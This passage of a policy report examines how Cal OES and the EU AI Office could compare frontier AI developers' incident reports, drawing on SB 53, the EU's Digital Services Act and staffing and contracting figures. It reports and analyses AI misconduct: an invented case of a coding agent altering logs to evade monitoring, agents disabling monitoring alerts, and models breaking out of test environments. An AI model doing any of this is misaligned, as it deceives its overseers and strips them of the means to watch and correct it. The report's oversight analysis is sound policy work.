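|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | 3 March 2027 | Whether other companies also give the day of discovery, or the day the behaviour began |
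| Why it qualifies | The model deceived us to avoid monitoring, outside a test, and this increased catastrophic risk | How the developer judged the increase in risk |
| Short, plain description | A coding agent altered log files. We removed its access and restored the logs | Which model and which monitoring software were involved, and why the model did it |
| Whether internal use was involved | Yes | How much the company uses the model internally |

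If a second developer files a similar report in May, the analyst can see that models at two companies have tampered with monitoring during internal use. This is valuable because the companies may not know about each other's incidents, and it would justify asking other developers whether they have checked their own logs.

But the analyst couldn't tell whether both companies had bought monitoring software from the same supplier, or which of them had noticed the problem sooner. Nor could the analyst calculate from either report how often this happens per hour of use. It would also be hard to tell why the other developers had reported nothing. They might have had no such incidents, had some without noticing, or decided that theirs didn't meet the legal definition.

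Cal OES could probably fix some of this without a new law. The text from Counsel Stack requires the reporting mechanism to include the four items but doesn't limit it to them. The agency could arguably add optional boxes for the model's name, the day the behaviour began, the cause and any outside software involved. Some companies' lawyers would advise leaving these blank, but a few completed forms would still help, and adding the boxes would cost very little.

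The law exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's Public Records Act. The secrecy probably makes companies more candid, but it also prevents outside researchers from comparing the reports, so hardly anyone else can if Cal OES doesn't.

### What a review can involve

Reading a report, checking that it has all four items and filing it could count as a "review". A more useful review would compare the report with the developer's published safety framework, its recent internal-use summaries and other companies' incidents. In the invented case, the reviewer might find that the developer had called tampering with logs very unlikely in its December summary. The reviewer would then have good reason to read the rest of the summary more sceptically and to check whether other developers had made the same assumption.

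None of this requires legal power, though the reviewer would need access to the restricted summaries. Cal OES could also test a model that is on sale, as any customer can, but not one that the developer uses only internally, as in the example.

If a developer won't answer a follow-up question, Cal OES can pass the incident report to the Attorney General, who has much stronger tools. Attorney General Rob Bonta has used one of them, a subpoena, to investigate incidents involving OpenAI's models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). He then sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Bonta argues that the company's practices are a public nuisance and that its safety promises are deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

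However, a referral to the Attorney General is a drastic response to a missing detail. If Cal OES made many referrals, companies would probably have lawyers write every report. It makes more sense to keep referrals for reports that look false.

Outside groups do some reviewing, using documents that developers have to publish. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and then released new models without doing so. Someone at Cal OES could make the same check for every large developer in a few days, but SB 53 doesn't require the agency to.

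An older state law, *Government Code section 11549.65* (Public.Law), also requires Cal OES to analyse, "as appropriate", the threats that generative AI poses to California's critical infrastructure, including any that could cause mass casualties, and to give the analysis to the Governor. This duty may be the best existing reason for Cal OES to read several developers' filings together. For example, if three companies' summaries described models that had become much better at attacking industrial control systems, that finding would clearly belong in the analysis. But the law covers only infrastructure, and "as appropriate" lets the agency decide when to do the analysis.

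### What is public about 2026

Cal OES doesn't appear to have published a count of the reports it received in 2026, or any statement about that summer's incidents. The Governor and the Attorney General responded publicly for the state. Cal OES may have had little to comment on, because developers may not have had to report the best-known incidents.

The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so it could qualify only under SB 53's deception category. That category excludes tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's models were in a test of hacking, so lawyers could argue either way. In September, the California Governor's Office ordered advice on widening the definition to cover "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers", which suggests that the Governor's staff thought the existing definition missed at least some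 of them.

A later case looks closer to the definition. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI is the first to judge whether that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. It isn't public whether the company reported the case to Cal OES.

The first annual report could therefore be very misleading about 2026. When the Governor announced the November proposals, he referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on other companies' platforms (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). An official count of zero or one for that year would be accurate under the law, but someone reading only that count would conclude that almost nothing had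 happened. Cal OES could prevent this by including a paragraph on the public incidents that fell outside the definition.

Three features of the law will also make the annual counts hard to compare:

- Each report covers the incidents that Cal OES has *reviewed* since the previous one, whenever they took place. If a vacancy delays reviews by three months, incidents move from one year's count to the next.
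- Reviewing the public's reports is optional, so the count could rise because staff had time to look at more of them.
- The report must be anonymous and must leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. With perhaps ten developers, "one case of a model disabling its monitoring" might be enough to identify the company, so officials may cut the details that other developers could learn from.

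No public information shows how far Cal OES has got with the report. The Assembly's budget staff treated 1 January 2027 as the deadline, but under the law the duty only begins on that date, so the agency could arguably deliver the report later in the year. In late August 2026, Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page listed no reports for 2026, compared with nine for 2025. This is weak evidence of delay, because the AI report wasn't yet due and the agency may not have updated the page.

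### The September executive order

Governor Newsom signed the executive order on 18 September 2026. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) described it as a change of mind, since Newsom had vetoed a bill two years earlier that contained some of the same ideas, including a "kill switch" for shutting down a model in an emergency. The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins happened between the veto and the order, as did the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone.

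The order gave the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration, until 16 November to advise on changes to the law. It had to cover at least four ideas:

- making large frontier developers host independent verification organizations (private bodies that the state will certify to assess AI models) for regular audits inside their labs;
- having those organizations check developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
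- requiring a kill switch and regular proof that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model.

The order named Cal OES as an agency to consult, although it is the only state agency that receives developers' confidential risk summaries. None of the four ideas is about what Cal OES should do with the information it already has.

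### What the Carnegie report recommends

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) on 10 November. Scott Singer led the writing, with twelve others. The paper starts from the dilemma that governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate AI too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Developers, who have much of the technical expertise, choose how to manage their risks and must disclose their reasons, while public bodies check what they disclose. This is the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani and colleagues recommended.

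The Carnegie writers recommend that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also say that how the state triages incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risk for years.

Triage deserves early attention, partly because changing the categories later would mean recoding old reports. For cross-company work, the most useful rule would prioritise incidents that could easily happen at another developer, even if they had done little harm so far. An incident in which a model disabled a widely used monitoring tool would then rank above a more expensive accident caused by one company's unusual set-up.

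Cal OES can't demand the evidence behind companies' claims, so the account of public bodies checking those claims overstates what California's present system can do. Better reporting alone wouldn't change that. If a developer had to write ten pages about an incident instead of one paragraph, Cal OES would have much more to analyse, but it still couldn't demand the evidence to check whether the report was true.

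Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, moved to Cal OES, where he can bring its ideas to the agency directly. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another writer, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an advisory group member, went to OpenAI. They did the work before they moved, so their moves aren't a strong reason to distrust the recommendations.

### What the Government Operations Agency recommends

The Governor released the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it as outside experts. Its proposals go much further than Carnegie's. The state would set baseline safety standards for AI companies, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

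Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) gives a more detailed list, including several ideas that matter more for comparing companies. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies. None of these recommendations is law.

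| Proposal | Effect on the information | Effect on the state's work |
|---|---|---|
| Report more kinds of incident | Near misses show patterns before a disaster | Many more reports to read |
| Report within 48 hours | Faster warnings, but thinner first reports | More follow-up questions |
| Baseline safety standards | Companies describe their safeguards in common terms | Staff have to write and update the standards |
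| Independent testing | Someone outside the company has checked its claims | Staff have to license auditors and read their findings |
| Disclose computing power used to automate AI development | One figure per company, in the same unit | Little, once officials have defined the term |
| Emergency shutdown orders | Little, apart from proof that shutdown works | Someone must be able to judge a crisis at any hour |

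The wider definition of an incident would probably help cross-company analysis the most, because it would include near misses. In the invented case, several developers might have reported small attempts to alter logs months before one became serious.

A 48-hour deadline could make the information in incident reports worse if California changed nothing else. Two days after discovering an incident, a company will often know what its model did but not why. Companies don't have to amend their reports, so Cal OES could be left with their first impressions. The EU's Code of Practice deals with this by requiring regular updates and a final report, and California could do the same.

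Independent testing would make companies' results comparable only if the auditors used the same methods. Otherwise, a difference between two companies' results might come from how their auditors tested them. The proposal for officials to assign the work could solve this, because the state could have one team test every developer's model for help with biological weapons and another test them all for hacking. It also addresses a problem that Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described to state senators in October. Saurous said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that they will be invited back.

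The figure on automated AI development would be the easiest to compare across companies. An analyst could use it to see which company was automating its research fastest. Officials would first have to decide whether a programmer's everyday use of a coding assistant counts as automated AI development.

### Who would do the extra work

Neither the Carnegie report's summary nor the Governor's announcement gives staff numbers for any of this. The proposals would raise money through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors. That money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, and wouldn't pay for analysts at Cal OES.

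By a rough estimate, the two existing positions would leave limited time for work beyond handling reports and summaries. If the "dozens" of incidents in the Governor's announcement meant 48 reports a year under a wider definition, these and the internal-use summaries would take 2,520 of the two people's 3,200 hours at the earlier example's rates. That would leave 680 hours for security, correspondence, public reports, the annual report and any comparison of companies. If developers reported 100 incidents a year, the reports alone would take 4,000 hours, more than the two people work.

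A smaller change would add little work. According to AVERI, a group that promotes auditing of frontier AI, the agency's report recommends counting companies that spend heavily on AI research as large frontier developers, whatever their revenue (Governor of California, *What they are saying*, 2026). If two more companies sent four summaries a year, reading them would take about 120 hours. California would learn about companies that may have very capable models but few customers.

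Shutdown authority would be the most demanding addition. Keeping one qualified person on duty at all times takes 8,760 hours a year, or about 5.5 full-time jobs. An emergency agency can reduce that by having its usual duty staff take the first call and keeping a specialist on standby. But the specialist would have to decide within hours whether a developer's account of a dangerous model was credible, and a mistake either way would have serious consequences. The Governor's announcement gives this power to "the state" and doesn't name an agency. If another body got both the shutdown power and the incident reports that go with it, Cal OES would lose most of its role. If Cal OES kept the reports, it would need a quick way to share them with that body.

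### Objections and what happens next

Most of the published reactions come from a page of praise that the Governor's office compiled, so they are not a fair sample. Some supporters on the page still pointed out gaps. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI called the report excellent but noted that it leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and pays auditors. He liked the proposals on incident reporting but warned that a lot depends on the exact legal text.

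Andrew Freedman, who favours independent verification and supports the report, expects arguments over logistics, timing, cost and how to divide power between the states and the federal government. The argument over power could be the most serious. President Trump wants to speed up AI development and has called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", according to Kuang, so California can't count on federal help.

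Speaking for Anthropic, where he is now chief global affairs officer, Cuéllar welcomed the attention to independent evaluation. OpenAI's public complaint is about the lawsuit. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Cross-company analysis could examine whether OpenAI's models misbehave more often than its rivals', but California currently collects too little information to answer that question.

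Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly to pass independent verification, "full incident reporting, and real shutdown authority". AVERI wanted Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

If a wider definition takes effect partway through 2027, the number of reported incidents will jump even if models behave as before. Cal OES could keep the figures comparable by recording whether each new incident would also have qualified under the original definition. This would take a few minutes per report, but it would have to start on the day the new definition applies.

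## What each institution has managed in other technical fields

The department that houses the AI Office has helped produce two reports that combine the risk assessments of all the largest online platforms, so it should be able to produce a basic cross-company report on AI. But those reports mostly summarize what companies and outside groups said, without judging who was right. Cal OES has helped run a public earthquake warning system since 2019, but federal and university scientists do most of the scientific work.

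### Two reports on online platforms

The closest European precedent is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, companies such as TikTok, Amazon and Google must assess the "systemic risks" of these services, including counterfeit goods and harm to children's mental health, and send the assessments to the Commission. DG CONNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, does much of the supervision, so one department handles separate risk reports from platforms and AI developers.

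Unlike the AI Act, the DSA explicitly requires regulators to analyse risks across companies. Under Article 35(2), a board of national regulators must work with the Commission to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks and the best practices for reducing them. One of the board's eight working groups handles the report, according to the European Commission's *DSA Board Working Groups*.

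The first report appeared in November 2025, about a year after the platforms published their first assessments. It ran to 48 pages, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. The regulators used documents the platforms had published, including risk assessments and transparency reports, and studies by academics and civil society groups. They sorted this material by the DSA's four broad kinds of risk and summarized what companies and outside groups had reported about each.

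Most of the findings were unsurprising. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) highlights the risks of terrorist content and child sexual abuse material on almost all platforms, counterfeit and unsafe goods on marketplaces, and recommendation systems promoting harmful posts to keep people's attention. The regulators also concluded that AI moderation can be a risk as well as a safeguard, since it catches illegal posts but also removes others for reasons companies don't fully understand.

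The European Board for Digital Services (2026) adopted its second report on 1 July 2026. It covers 23 platforms and two search engines over the year to 16 February 2026, so the regulators finished it within five months of that date. Besides the risk assessments, they used independent audits, a public database of moderation decisions, commissioned studies and submissions from 33 outside organizations.

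The AI Office could copy some of the report's methods. The report includes risks that no company had reported if several independent experts or groups had corroborated them, so it depends less on what companies choose to mention. It also groups many of the safeguards by type of service, so readers can see what marketplaces do without reading about measures that only make sense for social media.

But the report attributes risks to "nearly all providers" or "some providers" without giving numbers, so a reader can't tell whether "some" means three or 15. With only 25 services, the regulators could easily have recorded which ones reported each risk and published the totals.

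The two reports also relied on the published versions of the companies' assessments, although the Commission receives fuller ones. They are therefore weak evidence that officials can combine confidential filings without revealing secrets, which would often be necessary for a public report on frontier AI.

### Why the reports avoid judgments

In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Watolla (2026) argued that the first report was largely a descriptive compilation. Readers couldn't trace most claims to particular sources, and the regulators hadn't examined which risks were most common or whether the platforms' safeguards worked.

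Comparing the platforms' own ratings would have been hard. In their 2024 assessments, Snapchat rated the severity of risks on three levels, Pinterest on four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X on five, while Google used no levels. They also defined severity differently. For example, TikTok considered what kind of people a risk affected, and Google didn't. So a 3 from Pinterest and a 3 from TikTok mean different things, and converting them to percentages wouldn't make them comparable.

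Meta's ratings for Facebook and Instagram are easier to compare because the company used the same tiers for both. It rated the risk from child sexual abuse material at tier 5 on Facebook and tier 4 on Instagram before accounting for safeguards, and at tier 2 on both afterwards. These ratings are still Meta's own assessments of its services. AI developers also choose their own risk levels, so officials comparing developers would have to set a common scale or rescore the evidence themselves.

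Watolla's criticism that the regulators covered only risks that had already materialized seems mistaken. The sentence quoted to support it means that the report describes risks rather than harms that have occurred.

A report that only describes safeguards can also mislead readers. Agence Europe reported that the first study had found the platforms' safeguards effective, but Watolla found that the regulators had listed the measures without considering whether they worked. If the AI Office listed developers' safeguards in the same way, some readers would probably take the list as official approval.

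The caution was partly deliberate. The regulators say in the second report that they aren't ranking risks, giving guidance or assessing anyone's compliance. The law asks for best practices, but they again decline to call any safeguard a "best" practice. They hope to identify some in later editions.

Enforcement probably explains much of this. The European Commission had opened 19 formal proceedings against platforms by the end of 2025, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). If regulators had praised a platform's safeguards in a public report, the platform's lawyers could have quoted the praise in its defence.

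The Commission can reach a firm judgment when it investigates one company. On 28 May 2026 it decided that the marketplace Temu had failed to properly assess the risk of illegal products on its site, its first such decision under the DSA's risk rules. Five weeks later, the second report quoted Temu's own account of why sellers might list non-compliant products, among several examples it presented neutrally. The AI Office will probably be just as careful in public while it considers investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, though it could write a blunter comparison for internal use.

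The Commission has also kept risk assessments more secret than it should have. It refused a journalist's request for X's first risk assessment, citing the company's commercial interests and an open investigation. Pisonero Hernández's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that in May 2026 the Ombudsman confirmed the refusal was maladministration, because officials had presumed the whole document was confidential without examining it individually. The DSA requires platforms to publish a redacted version of their assessments, so researchers would probably have even less success getting AI filings that companies don't have to publish.

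It is too early to tell whether the cross-platform reports change what companies do. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress in how the platforms' second assessments dealt with elections and public debate. But the platforms published those assessments in November 2025, the same month as the first cross-platform report, so they had no time to learn from it.

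### The staff and fees behind the reports

The largest platforms pay for their own supervision. The Commission estimates next year's costs and divides them among the companies, but can't charge any of them more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the previous year, as Euronews reported. The Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024 to cover its work in 2025, and spent €42.6 million of it.

| What the fees paid for in 2025 | Cost |
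|---|---|
| Staff, about 138 full-time equivalents | €21.2 million |
| Expertise from the EU's intellectual property office | €5.0 million |
| IT support from other Commission departments | €4.6 million |
| Outside experts, nearly all in IT | €3.6 million |
| Nine contracts for technical support on subjects such as scams and child protection | €3.5 million |
| Databases, software and equipment | €2.8 million |
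| European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency | €1.0 million |
| Meetings, travel, training and recruitment | €0.9 million |

The 138 staff are nearly twice the 71 people in the AI Office's safety and regulation units, but the annual report can have taken only a small part of their time. At 120 hours per service, the figure used earlier for an AI model report, reading 25 services' documents would take 3,000 hours, or about 1.9 full-time equivalents, which is 1.4% of the staff. Most of the staff's work was enforcement, including more than 80 requests for information in 2025 and a €120 million fine against X.

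The Commission also hired quickly, recruiting 80 people for DSA work in 2025, 54 of them for DG CONNECT. The AI Office's hope of adding about 40 people in 2027 is therefore realistic for this department, at least for lawyers and policy staff. Two-thirds of the 138 staff were contract agents, so a team made up mostly of contract agents can do this kind of work.

Lack of money did not limit the DSA team's work. More than a quarter of the fees charged to platforms for 2025 went unspent, about half of that because new staff arrived later than planned. In its *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026), the European Commission plans for 270 full-time equivalents in 2027, almost double the 2025 figure, at a total cost of €58.5 million. The platforms will pay €42.9 million of that, because the Commission is deducting the 2025 surplus.

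The AI Office has no comparable levy on frontier developers. A fairly small one would cover its present staff. At the Commission's 2025 rates, 71 people would cost between €9 million if all were contract agents and €17 million if all were officials. The higher figure is less than a third of the €54.8 million platforms paid in 2025. But copying the DSA's cap would be a mistake, because an AI company that makes no profit would pay nothing, however dangerous its models.

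Lawmakers should also expect lawsuits. When the Commission finished its report in March 2026, companies including Meta, TikTok, Google and Amazon had 11 court cases pending over the fees. All of them had still paid their latest bills on time.

### The transparency centre

The Commission launched the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) in April 2023 to give the DSA team scientific help. It belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, which also works on AI models. According to ECAT's *About ECAT* (2026), its staff inspect and test platforms' algorithms, advise on access to data and study how to measure systemic risks.

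FedScoop's *Europe's fight for AI transparency faces staff and pacing challenges* reported that ECAT had 35 full-time staff in late 2024. The €1 million from platform fees would pay for only about eight contract agents, so most of ECAT's money presumably comes from elsewhere in the Commission.

ECAT has faced two of the AI Office's problems. It struggles to compete with private salaries, and one of its researchers told FedScoop that there were no standard methods for evaluating algorithms. Clara Helming of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, said ECAT's published papers were useful but mostly traditional academic work that didn't draw on its privileged access to platforms. Much of ECAT's work for investigations is confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge its quality.

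Technology Times reported that ECAT had also built a tool to help officials work through the platforms' risk assessments. If so, the AI Office may be able to adapt it. But the article misstates the supervisory fee as 1%, so its account of the tool may not be reliable either.

### Earthquake warnings

Earthquake early warning works because electronic signals travel faster than seismic waves. Stations near where an earthquake starts detect the first movement. Software then estimates its location and size and alerts people farther away, who may get a few seconds to take cover.

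California began its earthquake early warning program in 2013, and Californians have received public alerts since 2019. The state's system is part of ShakeAlert, which also covers Oregon and Washington, according to Cal OES's *CEEW Business Plan Update 2025* (2025). The US Geological Survey, a federal science agency, runs ShakeAlert with state and university partners.

The federal government has paid for much of the science. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role* estimates that the Geological Survey spent $132 million on early warning from 2006 to 2021, and that nonfederal partners contributed $84 million to ShakeAlert from 2012 to 2021. California added $17.3 million for operation and maintenance in 2020 (Cal OES, *As Trump erodes the nation's disaster response*), enough to pay for Cal OES's present SB 53 work for 28 years.

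Cal OES has mainly funded, coordinated and promoted California's earthquake early warning system. Seismologists at Berkeley used its money to develop the MyShake app, a main way of delivering the alerts, according to the conference abstract *Beyond Earthquakes*. Google built the warnings into Android phones. A team of university researchers and consultants also carried out the study of whether the system is worth its cost, described in UC Berkeley's *California Earthquake Early Warning System (CEEWS) Benefit-Cost Assessment*. They found that smartphone alerts had succeeded and that alerts over schools' loudspeakers had untapped potential.

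Cal OES says the earthquake early warning system gave people useful seconds of warning in several 2024 earthquakes, including ones near Malibu and El Centro. The agency regularly updates a public plan for the program. *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update 2026* (2026) covers progress, spending, contracts and advice from an outside board. So Cal OES can report regularly on a technical subject, but these reports are mostly about how the program is going, which is much easier to write about than the risks inside other organizations.

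### Wildfires and chemical spills

Cal OES is more directly involved in analysis at the Wildfire Forecast and Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which it leads jointly with the state's fire department, CAL FIRE. A 2019 law created the center to gather and analyse weather and fire information and share it among government agencies, tribes, utilities and universities. Like cross-company analysis, this work requires combining several organizations' information into one assessment.

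Creating the center didn't guarantee that its analysis would reach people in a useful form. In April 2026, lawmakers were considering a bill that would require it to send written reports to local emergency managers before life-threatening fire weather. The bill's author argued that the state needed to make full use of its existing forecasting abilities. Cal OES could similarly receive years of summaries from AI developers about the risks of using their models internally without anyone using them to issue a warning.

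The new wildfire duties would cost Cal OES about $3.3 million in the first year and $3.1 million a year after that, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2473* (2026). The money would pay for five more positions and a one-time consulting contract, and CAL FIRE would have its own costs. The yearly amount is five times Cal OES's budget for SB 53, even though the wildfire center already exists and can draw on the National Weather Service's forecasts. The wildfire staff would also have to train local managers, but the estimate still suggests that two positions are very few for starting a new kind of risk analysis.

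The reports would go out through the California State Warning Center, which Cal OES staffs around the clock. The center also takes calls about hazardous-material spills, mainly to pass them on to the agencies that respond. That experience would be useful for urgent AI incidents. But comparing AI incidents requires understanding their causes, and an official can forward a report of a chlorine leak without that understanding.

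### A technical project that went badly

Cal OES has done much worse at replacing California's emergency phone system. In 2018 it expected to finish by 2022 and to spend $132 million over five years, plus $40 million a year to run the new system. The state has since spent $456.6 million, mostly on monthly service charges, and the completion date has moved to 2030, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review.

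The agency paused the project in late 2024, after reports of lost or misrouted calls at some of the first 23 dispatch centers to start switching over. It had divided the work among four suppliers, which it later said made faults harder to resolve. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers on the budget, criticized the lack of close oversight and said the agency hadn't explained the costs of the alternatives it considered.

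Cal OES's record of reporting to lawmakers is more relevant to SB 53 than its work on the phone network, because handling a few dozen reports from AI developers doesn't require a huge computer system. The Senate committee's staff wrote that the agency's earlier updates "did not mention or understated significant challenges". If its own reports on AI left out or played down problems in the same way, lawmakers might not learn that it lacked the experts to assess what developers had sent.

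### What frontier AI lacks

Seismic stations in Malibu and El Centro both measure ground motion, so software can combine their readings directly. The DSA team had no such common measure for platforms' risks, and its reports stayed descriptive. AI risk data is more like platform data than seismic data, because two developers' results often come from different tests.

Earthquakes also provide plenty of practice, because small ones are far more common than large ones and each shows within seconds whether the system estimated the shaking correctly. Cal OES could therefore point to several moderate earthquakes in a single year as evidence that its warnings work. The equivalent for AI would be near misses, most of which SB 53 does not cover. A developer's claim that its model couldn't help someone build a biological weapon might not face a real test for years, and that test could be a disaster.

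Old seismic records stay useful because the physics of earthquakes doesn't change. AI developers release new models every few months, so a record of how often 2024's models deceived their users would be a poor guide to how often 2027's will. The AI bodies would have to repeat some of the same tests on each new generation of models, not just wait for a long data series.

Openness has also helped outsiders find weaknesses in official work. Platforms must publish their risk assessments, so Watolla could show without special access that the platforms' severity scales didn't match. The AI Office's model reports and Cal OES's internal-use summaries are mostly confidential, so outsiders probably wouldn't notice if officials wrongly treated two companies' ratings as equivalent. Officials could reduce this risk by publishing the definitions behind their comparisons, even when they can't publish the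 data.

The legal duty behind the DSA reports would be much easier to reproduce. It led regulators to publish two cross-platform reports in eight months, while they were also busy with investigations. By the rough estimate above, reading the companies' documents took about two people's time, and there are fewer frontier AI developers than large platforms. A similar duty for the AI Office would take little staff time, and lawmakers could improve on the DSA version by requiring the office to state how many companies each finding is based on.

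## Help from contractors, outside experts, safety institutes and other agencies

Both bodies could use outside help, but only the AI Office has arranged much of it. It has €9.08 million in contracts for risk testing and a panel of 60 independent experts. California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one or gives Cal OES access to the results. Confidentiality rules also limit what each body can share with its partners, and the two would probably need a developer's consent to compare reports of the same incident.

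### The AI Office's contracts

In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for technical help with assessing the risks of general-purpose models, with a total budget of €9,080,000 (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). It split the work into six separate contracts, called lots. SamuelK (2025), a procurement adviser, listed the value of each lot for potential bidders in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*.

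| Lot | Value | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | €1.8 million | Group led by FAR.AI |
| Cyberattacks | €2 million | Unclear |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | Unclear |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Lead unclear; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Group led by Technopolis |
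| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Unclear |

FAR.AI is a non-profit that researches AI safety. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its partners on the CBRN contract are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks, with three more organizations as subcontractors. The consultancy Technopolis Group is working with the research organization TNO, several smaller firms, and academics from Leiden and Oxford on a project that runs to the end of 2028. Technopolis also helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice, so it already knows the commitments that companies report on.

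The European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* tender notice sets out similar tasks for the five contracts on specific risks. The contractors hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and what level of ability should count as dangerous. They build new tests that only the Commission may use, adapt existing public ones, and write a standard procedure and reporting template. They also brief the Office regularly on new models, safeguards and incidents. On request, they run harder studies, such as red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) and uplift studies (measuring how much a model helps people do something dangerous).

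For cross-company analysis, the standard procedure could be the most valuable of these. If the Office ran the same private test in the same way on eight developers' models, it could compare the results on one scale. Because the test was private, companies couldn't train their models on the questions in advance. But a developer can often record what testers send through its API, so the test might stop being private after its first use. The Office could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, or by making the developer promise not to keep the questions.

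If all the contracts last three years, as the two known ones do, they cost about €3 million a year. At the Commission's 2025 staff costs, that would pay for roughly 13 officials or 24 contract agents. This is a big addition to a safety unit of 40 people.

Each contract is still small. The CBRN contract is worth €600,000 a year, shared by six organizations, which buys 4,000 hours of work at an assumed €150 an hour. Repeating the main tests behind one model report took 864 hours in the earlier example, so the whole sum would cover fewer than five such checks a year, with nothing left for workshops, new tests or briefings. The contractors can give the Office good tools, but the Office will have to do much of the testing itself or pay for more.

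### What to buy and what to keep in-house

Using contractors avoids two of the AI Office's worst hiring problems. The EU citizenship rule for contract agents doesn't apply to a contractor's employees, and a contractor can pay them more than the Commission's scales allow. FAR.AI and SecureBio are based in the United States, so the Office is already getting help from people, most of whom it couldn't hire. Contracting also suits skills the Office needs only occasionally. For example, it might have a full week's work for a nuclear materials specialist twice a year.

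Even the much larger UK AI Security Institute pays outside organizations to test models. In July 2025 it gave Rethink Priorities UK a contract, worth an estimated £2.5 million, for research and tests on models' hacking and autonomous abilities, according to Find a Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. The contract attracted 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms, which suggests that many organizations want this work. An earlier £2.3 million contract paid for running a fund that commissioned tests from outsiders (Contracts Finder, 2025). The institute hoped this would "massively increase" the number of tests it could use. It also commissioned a roughly £64,000 review of its own risk assessment methods, according to a notice on Find a Tender.

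There are also good reasons to keep some of the work in-house. Officials who can't assess a test themselves have to trust the contractor's account of it, which is little better than trusting the developer's. And if the people who built the CBRN tests leave when their contract ends in early 2029 and nobody at the Office knows how the tests work, the Office may be unable to repeat them on the next generation of models, which it would need to do to see a trend.

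Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the field is small. AI developers are obvious customers for any organization that can test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons. A contractor might be lenient with a developer that could hire it next year, or use what it learned from one client in its work for another. The Office could require contractors to disclose their work for developers and bar them from testing those developers' models, but a strict rule might leave it with no qualified contractors.

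Some organizations also work for more than one government. SecureBio (2026), a partner on the CBRN contract, had already won a US government contract for tests of biological threats. Sharing a contractor helps governments use similar methods, but they may also make the same mistakes. If the contractor underestimates one route to a biological weapon, two governments could overlook it, and each could become more confident because the other agrees.

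SamuelK worried instead that EU contracts on AI tend to go to consultants who are good at paperwork but know little about AI. SamuelK has an interest in saying this, because SamuelK's company sells help with bids. The CBRN contract, at least, went to specialists.

Contractors should probably build the tests and run the most specialized ones, while the Office decides which companies' claims to check, compares the results and judges how much risk is acceptable. That last decision needs particular care because the contractors will propose danger thresholds in their workshops. A biologist can estimate how much a model would help an amateur, but how much help the public should tolerate is a political question. The Office could also assign a staff member half-time to each contract to learn to run the tests. Six contracts would take three full-time equivalents.

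### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed the AI Act's scientific panel on 1 June 2026. It has 60 independent experts on subjects including frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for two years and focus on general-purpose AI. They give advice and can send the Office formal alerts about systemic risks.

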